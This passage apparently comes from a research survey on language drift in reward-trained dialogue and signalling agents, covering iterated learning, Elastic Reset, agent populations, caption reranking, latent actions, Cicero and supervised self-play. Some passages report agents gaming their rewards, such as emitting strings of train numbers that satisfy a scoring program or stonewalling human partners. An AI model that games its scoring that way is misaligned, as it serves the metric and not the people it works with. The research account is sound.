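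Neither SIL nor S2P handled rare words well. For a picture of a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the SIL speaker wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad", and the S2P speaker wrote "a man's being a kind of a kind of a kind". On a simpler caption, the pretrained speaker had described men in blue uniforms as wearing black, and SIL corrected the color to blue.

Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English translations. When people could read the French as well, they preferred SIL to training on the task alone 88% of the time. They preferred SIL to S2P 63% of the time, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. They still preferred a person's translation to SIL's 77% of the time.

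In the same game, a KL penalty led to lower scores in both languages than training on the task alone. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's entropy bonus. But their penalty measured the distance from a language model trained on captions, which has no information about the French sentence, so the result doesn't show how a penalty based on the pretrained speaker would have performed.

### Combining imitation with human data

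In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found a weakness in each method. When they ran the translation game for longer, the English of S2P agents suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and this happened in repeated runs. A larger $\alpha$ only delayed the collapse and also lowered the German score. The earlier comparison measured each run when its German was at its best, so it may have missed the collapse. This result counts against the view that a permanent human-language objective is enough to keep agents in English.

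SIL avoided the collapse, but its speaker assigned a much lower probability to translations that people had written. Its own messages could still be fluent, because a speaker that relies on a narrow range of common phrases can produce likely English while assigning little probability to the many other ways people might say the same thing.

Lu and colleagues combined the two methods in supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL). The teacher trains with the S2P objective, so it continues to learn from human translations while it trains on the task. The student then imitates only the teacher. SSIL matched the German scores of SIL and S2P, did not collapse, and ended with the highest English BLEU of the three. It gave human translations a higher probability than SIL did, but a lower one than S2P did.

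Simply adding human sentences to the student's examples made for unstable training, and even the best mixture did worse than SSIL. Lu and colleagues suggest that mixing two kinds of language disrupts the imitation because the student no longer has one consistent set of patterns to learn.

To explain the collapse of S2P, they compared the gradients of its two objectives. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights improves an objective fastest. If $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{human}}$ are the two gradients for the speaker, their cosine similarity is

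$$\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{human}}}{\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{human}}\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A negative value means that a small step that improves one objective makes the other worse. The similarity stayed around zero early in S2P training and turned negative just as the English collapsed. It did not turn negative with SSIL.

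The conflict may arise because the human data were TED talks and the task used picture captions, and the two have different vocabularies. If so, human data closer to the task might have prevented the collapse. But the conflict and the collapse only coincided, and Lu and colleagues say they do not know how conflicting gradients would cause the drift.

### Going back part of the way

SIL retrains an agent on its teacher's messages, but a designer can also move the agent's weights directly back towards the pretrained model. Elastic Reset, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, does this and avoids the stalled progress that Lu and colleagues found when they started every student from the pretrained model.

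It keeps a second set of weights, $\bar\theta$, which follows the weights in training, $\theta$, at a distance. After each update,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

where $\eta$ is a number slightly below 1. This is an exponential moving average, in which recent weights count for more than old ones. At regular intervals, the model in training takes on the averaged weights, and the average itself returns to the pretrained weights.

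Suppose one weight was 0 after pretraining and has since risen to 10, while its average has reached 6. The reset puts the weight at 6 and the average at 0, and training continues. The model keeps part of what it has learned, but each reset pulls it back towards the pretrained model because the average restarts from the pretrained weights every cycle.

The developers report that the model recovers quickly after a reset and earns a higher reward, with less drift, in the same number of steps. Elastic Reset achieved the best results to date on a small translation benchmark that uses an intermediate language. It also beat all the rival methods in a film-review test that used a reward for sentiment as a stand-in for people's preferences. The largest test used LLaMA-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, as a chatbot for technical questions, and the method improved both performance and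 alignment. By contrast, the translators in the SIL and SSIL experiments were small networks trained for a single purpose.

Elastic Reset needs no human data during fine-tuning, but it depends on the quality of the pretrained model. A reset can restore good English only if the pretrained model produced it, and it also pulls the model back towards its original mistakes.

### Several partners

Agarwal and colleagues change whom the agents talk to, without altering their weights outside of training. They argue that people keep to a common language because they have to talk to many others, and a separate private language for each person would be very inefficient. They therefore trained visual dialogue agents in small communities of either one questioner and three answerers or three questioners and one answerer. For each batch of pictures, the program randomly picked one of the three to hold full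 ten-round dialogues with the single agent on the other side, and both learned from the reward.

Suppose the questioner and one answerer begin to use "goggles" for any snowy scene. When the questioner next asks another answerer about goggles, it gets an answer about actual goggles, so the questioner's guess gets worse. The new meaning can last only if all three answerers adopt it.

The communities kept their English much better than the single pair, whose dialogue had become barely readable. The table gives the average ranks from the 61 judges (1 is best, 4 is worst) and the answerer's MRR on human questions.

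| Agents | Relevance of questions | Grammar of questions | Relevance of answers | Grammar of answers | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 2.20 | 0.610 |
| One questioner, one answerer | 3.57 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 0.459 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.05 | 0.601 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.98 | 0.590 |

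The judges ranked the communities about level with the pretrained agents. The community with three questioners did significantly better than the one with three answerers on answer relevance and overall coherence.

The communities also kept the benefit of training on reward. The pretrained agents' picture guesses got worse with every round of dialogue, while those of the single pair and both communities held steady. None of them improved, even though the questioner had more information each round. Agarwal and colleagues think the networks forget earlier rounds. The lack of improvement would also fit the finding of Mironenco and colleagues that the guesses depend mostly on the caption.

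The comparison is somewhat uneven because all the systems trained for the same time. In a community, each of the three interchangeable agents took part in only about a third of the dialogues, so it had fewer reward updates and less opportunity to drift. This can't fully explain the results, because the single answerer in the community with three questioners learned from every dialogue and still produced the highest-ranked answers. But its partners changed more slowly than they would have in a pair, and that alone may have reduced its drift. To separate the effect of fewer updates from the effect of having several partners, the researchers would have had to give every agent the same number of updates.

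The three partners also began as exact copies of one pretrained agent. They could diverge only through randomness in their dialogues, and they all played the same game for the same reward. If a new use of a word helps one partner, it may well help the others, so the whole community could drift away from English together. A community of agents makes a private code harder to develop, but it still includes no people.

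### Several tasks

If one task rewards a new meaning for a word, another task that uses the same word may not. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, apply this idea to agents that work in pairs, where an instructor gives orders in English and an executor carries them out. They train one executor with several instructors, each with its own task. They took the idea partly from human languages, where frequently used words change more slowly and larger populations lose fewer words.

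The analysis begins with a game small enough to solve exactly. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue", and the executor then pushes a button. In the first task, the correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square.

Let $a$ be the probability that the instructor sends the English order for the right button, and $b$ the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the order. The expected reward is

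$$J = ab + (1-a)(1-b),$$

because the pair also succeeds when both are wrong. Training changes $a$ in proportion to $b - \tfrac12$, and $b$ in proportion to $a - \tfrac12$. If we add the two changes, $a + b - 1$ grows in proportion to itself. If it starts above zero, it moves up and the pair ends in English. If it starts below zero, it moves down and the pair ends with the two orders swapped.

Suppose the executor starts with mostly correct English, at $b = 0.7$, but the instructor starts at $a = 0.2$. Their sum, 0.9, is less than 1, so the executor loses its English and learns to push blue when told to push red.

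We can add a second task in which the buttons are reversed, so that blue is right for the triangle. It has its own instructor, and both instructors start out saying "push red" for the triangle 20% of the time and "push blue" the other 80%. "Push blue" is wrong in the first task but right in the second. At the start, the first task therefore pulls $b$ down by $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, and the second pulls it up by 0.3, so the two pulls cancel.

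The instructors, however, do change, because the executor still mostly pushes the button named in the order and each instructor earns more by naming the right one. As they improve, both tasks begin to increase $b$. Jacob and colleagues prove that an executor that starts above 0.5 never drifts in this game, whatever habits the instructors initially share.

The proof depends on the exact symmetry of the two tasks, instructors with identical starting habits, and agents that each have only one number to learn. Jacob and colleagues leave more general games for later work and turn to an experiment.

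They used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and attack the enemy's base. The agents first learned from 5,392 games between human instructors and executors, which contained 76,045 orders, and then trained on wins and losses. The instructor could choose only among the 500 most common human orders, so its sentences stayed grammatical and only their meanings could drift. The researchers created new tasks by changing the units' strengths, for example making dragons invulnerable to archers.

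The test for drift paired each trained executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. The table gives the share of games won under the original rules.

| Executor's training | Games per set of rules | Wins with its own instructor | Wins with the imitating instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | Standard | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Original rules | Three times as many | 86.9% | 59.2% |
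| Three sets of rules | Standard | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three sets of rules | Three times as many | 90.6% | 67.2% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because both executors had played the same total number of games. The executor trained on the original rules won far more often with its own instructor, but it lost this advantage completely when an instructor that used orders as people do took over, so much of its success had depended on its particular partner. Some of the drop in every row must also have occurred because an instructor that only imitates people is a weaker strategist.

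Jacob and colleagues also checked the executors' actions directly. They gave orders to build a certain type of unit and recorded how often the executor built a different one. Summed over all unit types, these error rates were 2.98 after training on the original rules and 1.98 after training on three sets of rules. Drift fell by a third, but a total of 1.98 is still about the same as always building the wrong unit for two types and never for the others.

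The meanings of some words changed more than others, especially "swordman". Spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so an executor won more often if it built spearmen when ordered to build swordmen. Varying the tasks can correct such a mistake only if some of them make swordmen the better choice. If spearmen were stronger under every set of rules, all the instructors would gain from the same misreading, and the word could change meaning for all of them at once.

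## The view that reward should choose sentences, not write them

In the strategy game MiniRTS, the instructor could only choose among 500 human orders, so reward could not damage its grammar. Some researchers apply this restriction more generally. They train one network on human language, keep its weights fixed, and use reward to train a separate part of the agent that decides what the network should say. Reward never changes the network that produces the words, so it can't teach that network to repeat "table" or call children punks. It can still teach the agent to mention what its partner needs to know.

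Lazaridou and colleagues describe this as separating "what" to say from "how" to say it. The agent learns how to speak from human language data, which need not come from the task, and reward only affects what it says.

### Picking one of 20 captions

They tested the idea in a referential game with Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 synthetic pictures with about six human captions each. Many of the pictures show two children, Mike and Jenny. The speaker describes a target picture, and the listener has to pick it over a second picture, the distractor. Both earn +1 if the listener picks the target and −1 otherwise.

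A caption can be true of the target picture without distinguishing it from the distractor. On the harder pairs, human listeners identified the target 81% of the time when a person picked one of its captions at random, and 97% of the time when that person could see both pictures and choose the most helpful caption. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the results suggest that the human captions usually contained enough information and that the speaker's main problem was choosing among them.

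The speaker has two parts. A captioner, trained on human captions and then frozen, receives only the target picture and generates 20 captions. A reranker, the only part trained with the reward, receives both pictures, scores the captions, and sends the best one.

Lazaridou and colleagues tried two kinds of reranker. Let $u_t$ be the target picture, $u$ the pair of pictures, and $p(s \mid u_t)$ the captioner's probability for caption $s$. The "product of experts" reranker scores each caption by

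$$q(s \mid u, t)\;p(s \mid u_t)^{\lambda},$$

where $q$ is a preference learned from reward. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the captioner's probability. The "noisy channel" reranker instead uses

$$\hat\rho(t \mid s, u)\;p(s \mid u_t),$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the speaker's estimate of the chance that a listener who receives $s$ will pick the target.

For example, suppose both pictures show Mike and Jenny beside a tent, but Jenny has a hat only in the target. The captioner proposes three captions:

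| Caption | Captioner's probability | Estimated chance that the listener picks the target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jenny and Mike are outside" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| "Jenny is wearing a hat" | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.333 |
| "The tent is in the tree" | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.050 |

If the noisy channel reranker starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every caption, it sends the first one, which the captioner ranks highest. Reward then raises the reranker's estimate for the second caption to 0.95, and the speaker sends that one instead. The third caption is false, because the tent is on the ground, but the training partner associates it with the target. The speaker would send it without the captioner's probability, which is low for this caption. In the actual experiment, a reranker with $\lambda = 0$ chose "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground.

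### Scores with trained partners and with people

Lazaridou and colleagues compared the rerankers with speakers whose captioner kept changing during reward training. Some of these speakers learned from captions first and then from reward, while others learned from both at once. The table shows results for the harder pairs. The last two columns show structural and semantic drift, where values closer to zero indicate less drift.

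| Speaker | Success with trained partner | Success with people | Log-probability without picture | Log-probability with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 | −7.7 |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% | −442.0 | −279.6 |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 | −10.8 |
| Captions and reward together, weak caption objective | 94% | 71% | −18.1 | −19.7 |
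| Captions and reward together, strong caption objective | 90% | 69% | −10.7 | −10.6 |
| Product of experts, $\lambda = 0$ | 92% | 81% | −10.2 | −8.8 |
| Product of experts, $\lambda = 1$ | 91% | 78% | −9.0 | −7.9 |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 86% | −10.0 | −8.6 |

People understood every speaker whose captioner learned from reward less well than they understood the original captioner, even when training included a KL penalty. The penalty did prevent most of the structural drift. The speaker trained with it produced "mike is sitting on the tent", whereas one message from training without it began "it is camping camping".

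All three rerankers did at least as well with people as the captioner did, though only the noisy channel's improvement was statistically significant. The noisy channel was also the only reranker that did better with people than with its training partner. The product of experts with $\lambda = 0$ scored 11 points lower with people than with its training partner, which indicates some pragmatic drift even though its captioner was frozen.

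The comparison with fine-tuning is not entirely fair, because the fine-tuned captioner received only the target picture, while the rerankers also had the distractor to compare it with. Some of the rerankers' advantage may come from this extra information rather than from the frozen weights. Lazaridou and colleagues explain that it is difficult to add a second picture to a captioner trained on one, a problem that reranking avoids.

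### How far a reranker can move the language

A reranker can only send a caption that the captioner has proposed. If the captioner proposes caption $s$ with probability $p(s)$ on each of $N$ independent draws, then

$$P(\text{send } s) \;\le\; 1-(1-p(s))^N \;\le\; N\,p(s).$$

When the message is chosen from 20 draws, a garbled sentence with a one-in-a-million chance on each draw has at most a 20-in-a-million chance of being chosen, however much reward it earns. A KL penalty, by contrast, allows any change that earns enough reward. Because reranking can make no message more than 20 times as likely, the KL divergence between the reranked messages and the captioner's is at most log 20, or about 3.0.

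Reranking protects less against common faults. If 1% of proposals are garbled, a set of 20 will include at least one garbled caption 18% of the time, and a reranker that earned more reward from garbled captions could send one whenever that happened.

The same limit applies to useful sentences. If the captioner proposes the most helpful caption once in a thousand draws, it will be among the 20 candidates only 2% of the time. The speaker would need about 700 draws for an even chance of finding it. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore expect reranking to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose proposals may have little to do with the situation. Better proposals helped the product of experts, whose success with people rose to 93% when it chose among human captions instead of the captioner's.

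### Bargaining with moves instead of words

An agent can avoid searching through finished sentences by deciding on the content first. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes such an agent, built to bargain over goods listed on the classifieds website Craigslist. The researchers collected 6,682 conversations in which people played buyers and sellers.

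The agent has three parts:

1. A parser uses simple rules to reduce the partner's message to a move. "How about 150?" becomes propose(150).
2. A manager chooses the next move from the earlier ones, for example counter(245).
3. A generator finds something a person said when making the same kind of move in a similar conversation, and fills in the new price.

The manager first learns to imitate the moves people made, and is then the only part trained with reward. It chooses among fewer than ten kinds of move, with rounded prices where needed, and has no control over the wording.

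People bargained with each agent and rated how human its behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Who people bargained with | Human-likeness | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 91% |
| Imitation of words | 3.0 | 75% |
| Imitation of moves | 3.3 | 84% |
| Reward for profit, choosing words | 1.7 | 31% |
| Reward for profit, choosing moves | 2.8 | 22% |
| Imitation of moves, with prices set by rules | 3.6 | 75% |

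The agents trained with reward to choose words ended up repeating a few sentences. Three sentences made up 81.6% of what the agent said when it was rewarded for profit, and all of it when it was rewarded for fair deals or long conversations. The agents that chose moves kept a wider range of sentences and learned recognisable tactics. For example, the agent rewarded for long conversations asked more questions as a buyer.

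However, He and colleagues left out the supervised updates on human language that Lewis and colleagues had used to keep their negotiators speaking English. He and colleagues therefore showed that using reward to choose moves works better than using it to train word choice without those updates. They did not test whether it also works better than training word choice with them.

Separating moves from words did not make the agent a good negotiator either. Like the negotiators of Lewis et al., the profit-seeking agent learned to insist on its demands until its training partner gave in, which drove real people away. He et al. got better results by replacing part of the learned strategy with a simple rule for offering a price halfway between the two sides' proposals.

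### Actions that the network discovers

A designer who lists the possible moves has to know the task well. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, let the network discover its own set of moves from human conversations. An encoder reads the conversation $c$ and picks a latent action $z$, a code with no meaning assigned in advance. A decoder then turns the code into a reply $x$. The probability of a reply is

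$$p(x \mid c)=\sum_z p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid c).$$

During pretraining, the encoder and decoder both learn to reproduce human replies. Reward then changes only $p(z \mid c)$, the encoder's choice of code. This makes it easier to learn which decisions led to success, because a 20-word reply involves one choice of code instead of 20 choices of words.

In the main experiments, each code had ten symbols with 20 possible values each, giving about 10<sup>13</sup> combinations. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the book, hat and ball negotiations and on MultiWoz, a collection of conversations about services such as train bookings. The MultiWoz score is the share of dialogues in which the agent provided all the information the user asked for.

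| Task and what reward could choose | Perplexity before → after reward | Task score before → after reward |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, words | 5.23 → 8.23 | 3.75 → 7.61 points |
| Negotiation, latent actions | 5.35 → 6.14 | 2.65 → 7.27 points |
| MultiWoz, words | 3.98 → 17.11 | 61.0% → 79.1% |
| MultiWoz, latent actions | 4.05 → 5.22 | 57.4% → 79.2% |

The two methods earned similar rewards, but latent actions damaged the language much less. In the negotiations, the agent that chose words kept the earlier remedy, the supervised updates of Lewis and colleagues, but still ended up with only five different replies across all test games. The agent with latent actions went from 58 different replies to 202.

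On MultiWoz, the agent that chose individual words produced strings of train numbers, days and places that satisfied the scoring program. Adding supervised updates improved its English but limited its reward. The agent with latent actions avoided this trade-off, although its replies also became less like the human ones (BLEU fell from 19.1 to 12.8). Both experiments used programs to calculate the scores, so they don't show whether people would have found the agents more useful.

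A frozen decoder can still produce bad English for some codes. The share of garbled replies depends on which codes the agent picks, and can be as high as the share for the worst code. When Zhao and colleagues used continuous numbers as codes, training was often unstable. They suspect that reward led the encoder to produce codes the decoder had never received during pretraining. An unusual combination of the ten symbols could also be new to the decoder.

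*Dialogue Action Tokens* (2024) applies a similar idea to large language models. It uses reward to train a small planner, which steers a frozen language model by placing a few learned vectors before the conversation. These vectors need not correspond to any words, so they could take the model outside the range of inputs it was trained on.

*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) applies latent actions to models that process both pictures and text. Reward trains the agent to choose one of 128 actions at each step, instead of one of about 152,000 words or pieces of words, and a frozen network turns the action into text. This scored 4% higher on average than reward training on the text itself. But the aim was to make exploration easier, and another language model judged the replies, so the result provides little evidence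 about drift. The agent also chooses an action for every word or piece of a word, which gives reward more control over the wording than one choice per reply would.

### Cicero

Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, separates planning from wording on a much larger scale. In the game, seven players compete for territory in Europe and often need one another's support. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, but their promises are not binding. They then all submit their orders at the same time.

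Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained the dialogue model only by imitation. They took a language model with 2.7 billion weights, already trained on internet text, and trained it further on messages from 40,408 human games. To connect the messages with plans, a second model labelled each message with the moves its sender and recipient would probably make if the conversation ended there. The dialogue model then learned to predict each message from these moves, the game so far and the conversation so far.

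During play, a planning program supplies the moves. If the plan is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with another player's support, the dialogue model may write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" In a test with 126 game situations, experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% of those from a model that did not receive the planned moves.

Reinforcement learning trained the models that estimate the value of a position and predict the players' moves. Self-play involved no conversations, which would have taken a great deal of computation to simulate. A KL penalty on moves kept the players close to a fixed policy learned from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues needed this penalty because moves, like language, follow conventions. An earlier self-play method achieved superhuman results in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several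 human players, because its moves did not fit their expectations.

Cicero also selects among finished messages. Filters remove nonsense, messages that contradict the plan, and messages that would lower the expected value of Cicero's planned move, for example by warning an opponent of an attack. The last filter uses estimated reward to choose sentences, much as a reranker does. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) place Cicero in a long line of systems that separate planning from language generation.

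In 40 games in an online league, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It is less clear how much its messages contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen further games with people. Cicero won nearly all of them, but it was less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was an AI. No one had told the players in the league games to look for an AI.

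Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven players could send messages. Playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 extra supply centres, the territories that count towards victory. The most useful form of communication was worth only 0.2 centres more than random messages from old games, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest that Cicero won mainly through its choice of moves, though messages may matter more to human players.

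Its plans also restricted what it could talk about. They consisted of moves on the board, so the planner could not instruct the dialogue model to ask a question or explain a decision. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer plans, but these would have been harder to label and more likely to take the dialogue model outside its training data.

### Ordinary sentences with private uses

Even when the speaker's words are fixed, the listener's interpretation of them can change, as in the "Mike has a hat" example. In that experiment, the product of experts could choose only among human captions of the target. Lazaridou and colleagues varied which of the agents' networks could change during training.

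| What reward training could change besides the reranker | Success with trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent's vision network | 88% | 92% |
| The speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% |
| Both agents' vision networks | 96% | 88% |

As the trained partner improved, people did slightly worse. People also develop special uses for ordinary words. *From partners to populations* (2021) gives the example of doctors, who can use common words among themselves in ways patients don't understand.

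A designer can look for private uses by testing the speaker with a listener it did not train with. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021), speakers that described coloured shapes succeeded in new games with their training listener but did worse with a separately trained one. These speakers wrote their own messages, but the same test would work for a speaker that only chooses among sentences.

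Lazaridou and colleagues also trained speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from well-chosen human captions. Success with people rose from 81% to 86% for the product of experts with $\lambda = 0$, and from 86% to 87% for the noisy channel. But the product of experts succeeded 93% of the time with this listener, seven points more than with people, so it had probably learned to choose some captions that the listener interpreted differently from how people would.

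## Does supervised learning have to come first?

Agents need human examples at some point, whether they learn English first or invent their own language first. A fair test therefore gives both orders the same examples and measures how well the agents then understand the human language. Lowe and colleagues ran this test in 2020. They use the term supervised self-play (S2P) for either order and for mixtures of the two.

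### The same examples, earlier or later

Their object-reconstruction game is the signalling game with a 60-word vocabulary, in which the listener must name all six properties of the speaker's object. A program supplied the target language, which stands in for English and has one word for each property value. A perfectly logical learner could work out this vocabulary from fewer than 20 well-chosen examples by noting which words and values keep appearing together, but neural networks need more examples.

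In the image game, the speaker describes a photograph and the listener picks it from a set of ten. The target language is a reduced English, taken from captions that people wrote. The agents' vocabulary has only 100 words, and up to 30% of a caption may consist of words outside it.

In both games, the score is how well the listener does with a speaker of the target language, on objects or pictures the listener has not trained on. Two agents that understand only each other would therefore score badly.

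Lowe and colleagues let agents learn from some of the human examples before or during self-play and held back the rest until self-play had ended. The splits ranged from holding back every example, so that the agents first invented their own language, to providing them all from the start, which worked best in both games. In the object game, agents given every example from the start needed the fewest examples to reach 95% accuracy. In the image game, they were the most accurate when every version had 10,000 examples.

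One of the three reasons Lowe and colleagues give for starting with supervised learning is that inventing a language is hard. Agents that start with random weights may never produce anything but meaningless messages, whereas human examples give them a working language to start from.

Invented languages also differ from the target language, so learning one may not help an agent learn the target. In the object game, self-play gave agents an advantage over supervised learning alone only if they started with at least 17 examples. In the image game, the researchers trained groups of 50 agents that had started with either 1,000 or 10,000 captions, then trained a single agent to copy each group. Each of these single agents could play with unfamiliar members of the group it copied, but the one from the 10,000-caption group did much better with a speaker of English.

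The third reason concerns what happens when agents that already have a code are trained on human examples. Lowe and colleagues studied this in a game small enough to follow word by word.

### Ten objects and ten words

The game has ten objects and ten words. Human examples for four of the words cut the number of one-to-one codes from 10! = 3,628,800 to 6! = 720, because only the other six words can vary. In self-play, the agents then assign each remaining word to a different object, because they lose reward if two objects share a word.

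But the reward is the same for all 720 codes, so self-play can't determine which of the remaining English words belongs to which object. If it is equally likely to settle on any of the codes, it will get one of these words right on average.

| Words fixed by human examples | One-to-one codes left | Average number of correct English words after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,628,800 | 1 |
| 4 | 720 | 5 |
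| 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |

Self-play adds only one correct word on average, no matter how many are missing. It gives the agents a complete code but teaches them little more English.

Now suppose self-play comes first, and the agents have learned to use "apple" for the lamp and "lamp" for the apple. A human example then teaches the listener that "apple" means the apple. The example doesn't include the word "lamp", so the listener still interprets "lamp" as the apple. Both words now mean the apple, leaving no word for the lamp. Lowe and colleagues found this kind of incoherence in their agents, which could solve the task before the human examples but not afterwards.

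With a random invented code and four corrected words, on average 2.4 of the other six words will duplicate a meaning in this way, leaving 2.4 objects with no word. On average, 4.6 words will be correct English, compared with 5 when the examples come first. In this small game, the order has little effect on how much English the listener knows and mainly affects whether the whole code still works.

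Self-play can help more in the object game with 60 words, because the examples overlap. Suppose an agent can't tell from its examples whether a word means "red" or "round", but already has another word for "round". If it took this word to mean "round" too, it would have no word for "red" and would do worse at the task, so self-play favours the correct meaning.

### Invented languages with the right structure

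In the object game, invented languages prepared an agent less well than populations trained on target examples first, even when the invented languages closely resembled the target. Lowe and colleagues tested an ideal case, in which a program generated languages with exactly the structure of the target, one word for each value. These languages differed from the target only in which word went with which value and in the order of the properties. An agent that learned from 50 populations using such languages, and then from examples of the target, needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as an agent that had learned from 50 populations trained on the target examples first.

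Much of this is probably due to how the agent learned. It was trained by distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the predictions of others. If 50 languages have different words for red, their average contains almost no information about any of these words. The languages share the rule that each value has its own word, but copying their predictions is a poor way to discover that rule. Lowe and colleagues accept that an agent that could discover the rule could use a few human examples to narrow down the possible languages.

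Some of the same researchers had already tried meta-learning, which is better suited to finding such rules, in *Seeded self-play for language learning* (Gupta, Lowe and colleagues, 2019). In meta-learning, an agent practises adapting to many languages so that it can pick up a new one from little data. In a similar game, a listener that had practised on program-written languages needed 60 examples of a new language to exceed 95% accuracy, while one with random starting weights needed 150. Practising on other languages can therefore reduce the amount of human data needed, if the agent learns from them how to pick up a new one. With only five practice languages, however, the listener overfitted to them and became worse at learning others as training continued.

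The listener needed even fewer examples, 20, when the practice languages came from agents that had themselves started with examples of the target language. Gupta and colleagues do not clearly state whether the 20 include those used to start the other agents. Their result also depends on practice languages that were programmed to have a guaranteed structure. Kottur and colleagues' agents developed such a structure only under tight restrictions on vocabulary and memory.

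### Why one supervised phase is not enough

Besides having examples from the start, agents can benefit from returning to them after self-play begins. In the image game, Lowe and colleagues found that schedules that kept returning to the captions did much better than one supervised phase followed by one phase of self-play.

| Schedule | How it works | Result in the image game |
|---|---|---|
| One phase of each | Supervised learning until it stops helping, then self-play | Much worse than the others |
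| Random | A random choice between a supervised update and self-play at every step | Close to the other mixed schedules |
| Alternating | Supervised learning first, then repeated rounds of self-play and supervised learning | Close to the other mixed schedules |
| Alternating, speaker frozen | The same, but the speaker's weights stay fixed after the first phase | Slightly better with English, but weak in self-play |
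| Alternating, speaker sometimes frozen | The same, but a random choice decides when the speaker's weights stay fixed | Slightly better with English |

The alternating schedule resembles the one Lewis and colleagues used for their negotiators. Freezing the speaker probably helped by preventing it from drifting away from English during self-play. But the gains were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the mixed schedules would rank the same way in another game.

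The random schedule gives the best evidence on whether supervised learning has to come first, because it has no supervised phase at the beginning. Three quarters of its updates used human captions, spread throughout training, and it did about as well as schedules that began with pretraining. The important thing in this game seems to be that human data influence the code both while it is forming and afterwards. Reusing the same captions takes more computing time but no more work from people.

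### Self-play as a regulariser

Self-play can improve agents' English over time, even though each round tends to pull them away from it. When Lowe and colleagues plotted a run that alternated self-play with supervised learning, the agents' performance on English usually fell after each round of self-play and rose during the next supervised round. Over many rounds, the trend was upward.

They explain this by comparing self-play to a regulariser, which is anything that keeps a network from fitting its examples too closely. An agent with 1,000 captions can learn to match them without learning to describe other pictures. Self-play penalises this solution, because the agents also have to succeed on pictures without captions. The supervised round then moves them back towards English, but from a different starting point. After many rounds, the agents tend to reach a code that fits both the captions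 and the task.

The agents that alternated in this way outperformed agents with supervised learning alone, both with 1,000 captions and with 10,000.

### Learning from 50 agents

Even with human data, a pair of agents could learn many different codes, and chance affects which one they learn. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs on the same 10,000 captions, starting each pair from different random weights. The agents often disagreed about a picture, and they played slightly better with their own partners than with others.

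The researchers used these differences by training a single student agent to reproduce the predictions of all 50. The student did significantly better with English than an agent from a single pair. In the ten-word game, 50 agents given the same four human examples would match on those four words and differ on the rest, so a student trained on all their predictions would learn the four firmly without adopting any one agent's version of the others. This method, called distillation, preserves what every agent learned from the human data and weakens what each developed on its own. It can't do this for agents trained without human data, because their codes have no words in common.

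Keeping all 50 agents and taking a majority vote worked better still, but it requires running 50 networks instead of one.

The benefit of a population depends on its members staying different. In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) argue that agents in a fixed population adapt to one another until they share the same private conventions. Gupta et al. instead let the population grow. A central listener practises with every speaker. The newest speaker then trains with this listener and again on the human examples, and the updated version joins the population as another speaker. A central speaker learns from a growing population of listeners in the same way.

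The table compares the speakers' messages with human ones. All methods had 5,000 human examples. The agents described either photographs in English or English sentences in German.

| Training | English captions (BLEU) | German sentences (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| S2P with one pair | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| Meta-learning with a fixed population | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Growing population | 29.3 | 25.2 |

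The German result is less impressive than it appears. The supervised speaker's score rose from 20.8 to 24.6 without any self-play when the researchers had it sample each word from the 40 most probable ones instead of always taking the most probable.

Gupta and colleagues also replaced the alternating supervised updates with a KL penalty, and the agents succeeded at the image game nearly as often. This supports the conclusion from the random schedule that agents need a lasting link to human language, and that designers can provide it in more than one way.

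### When human text is scarce

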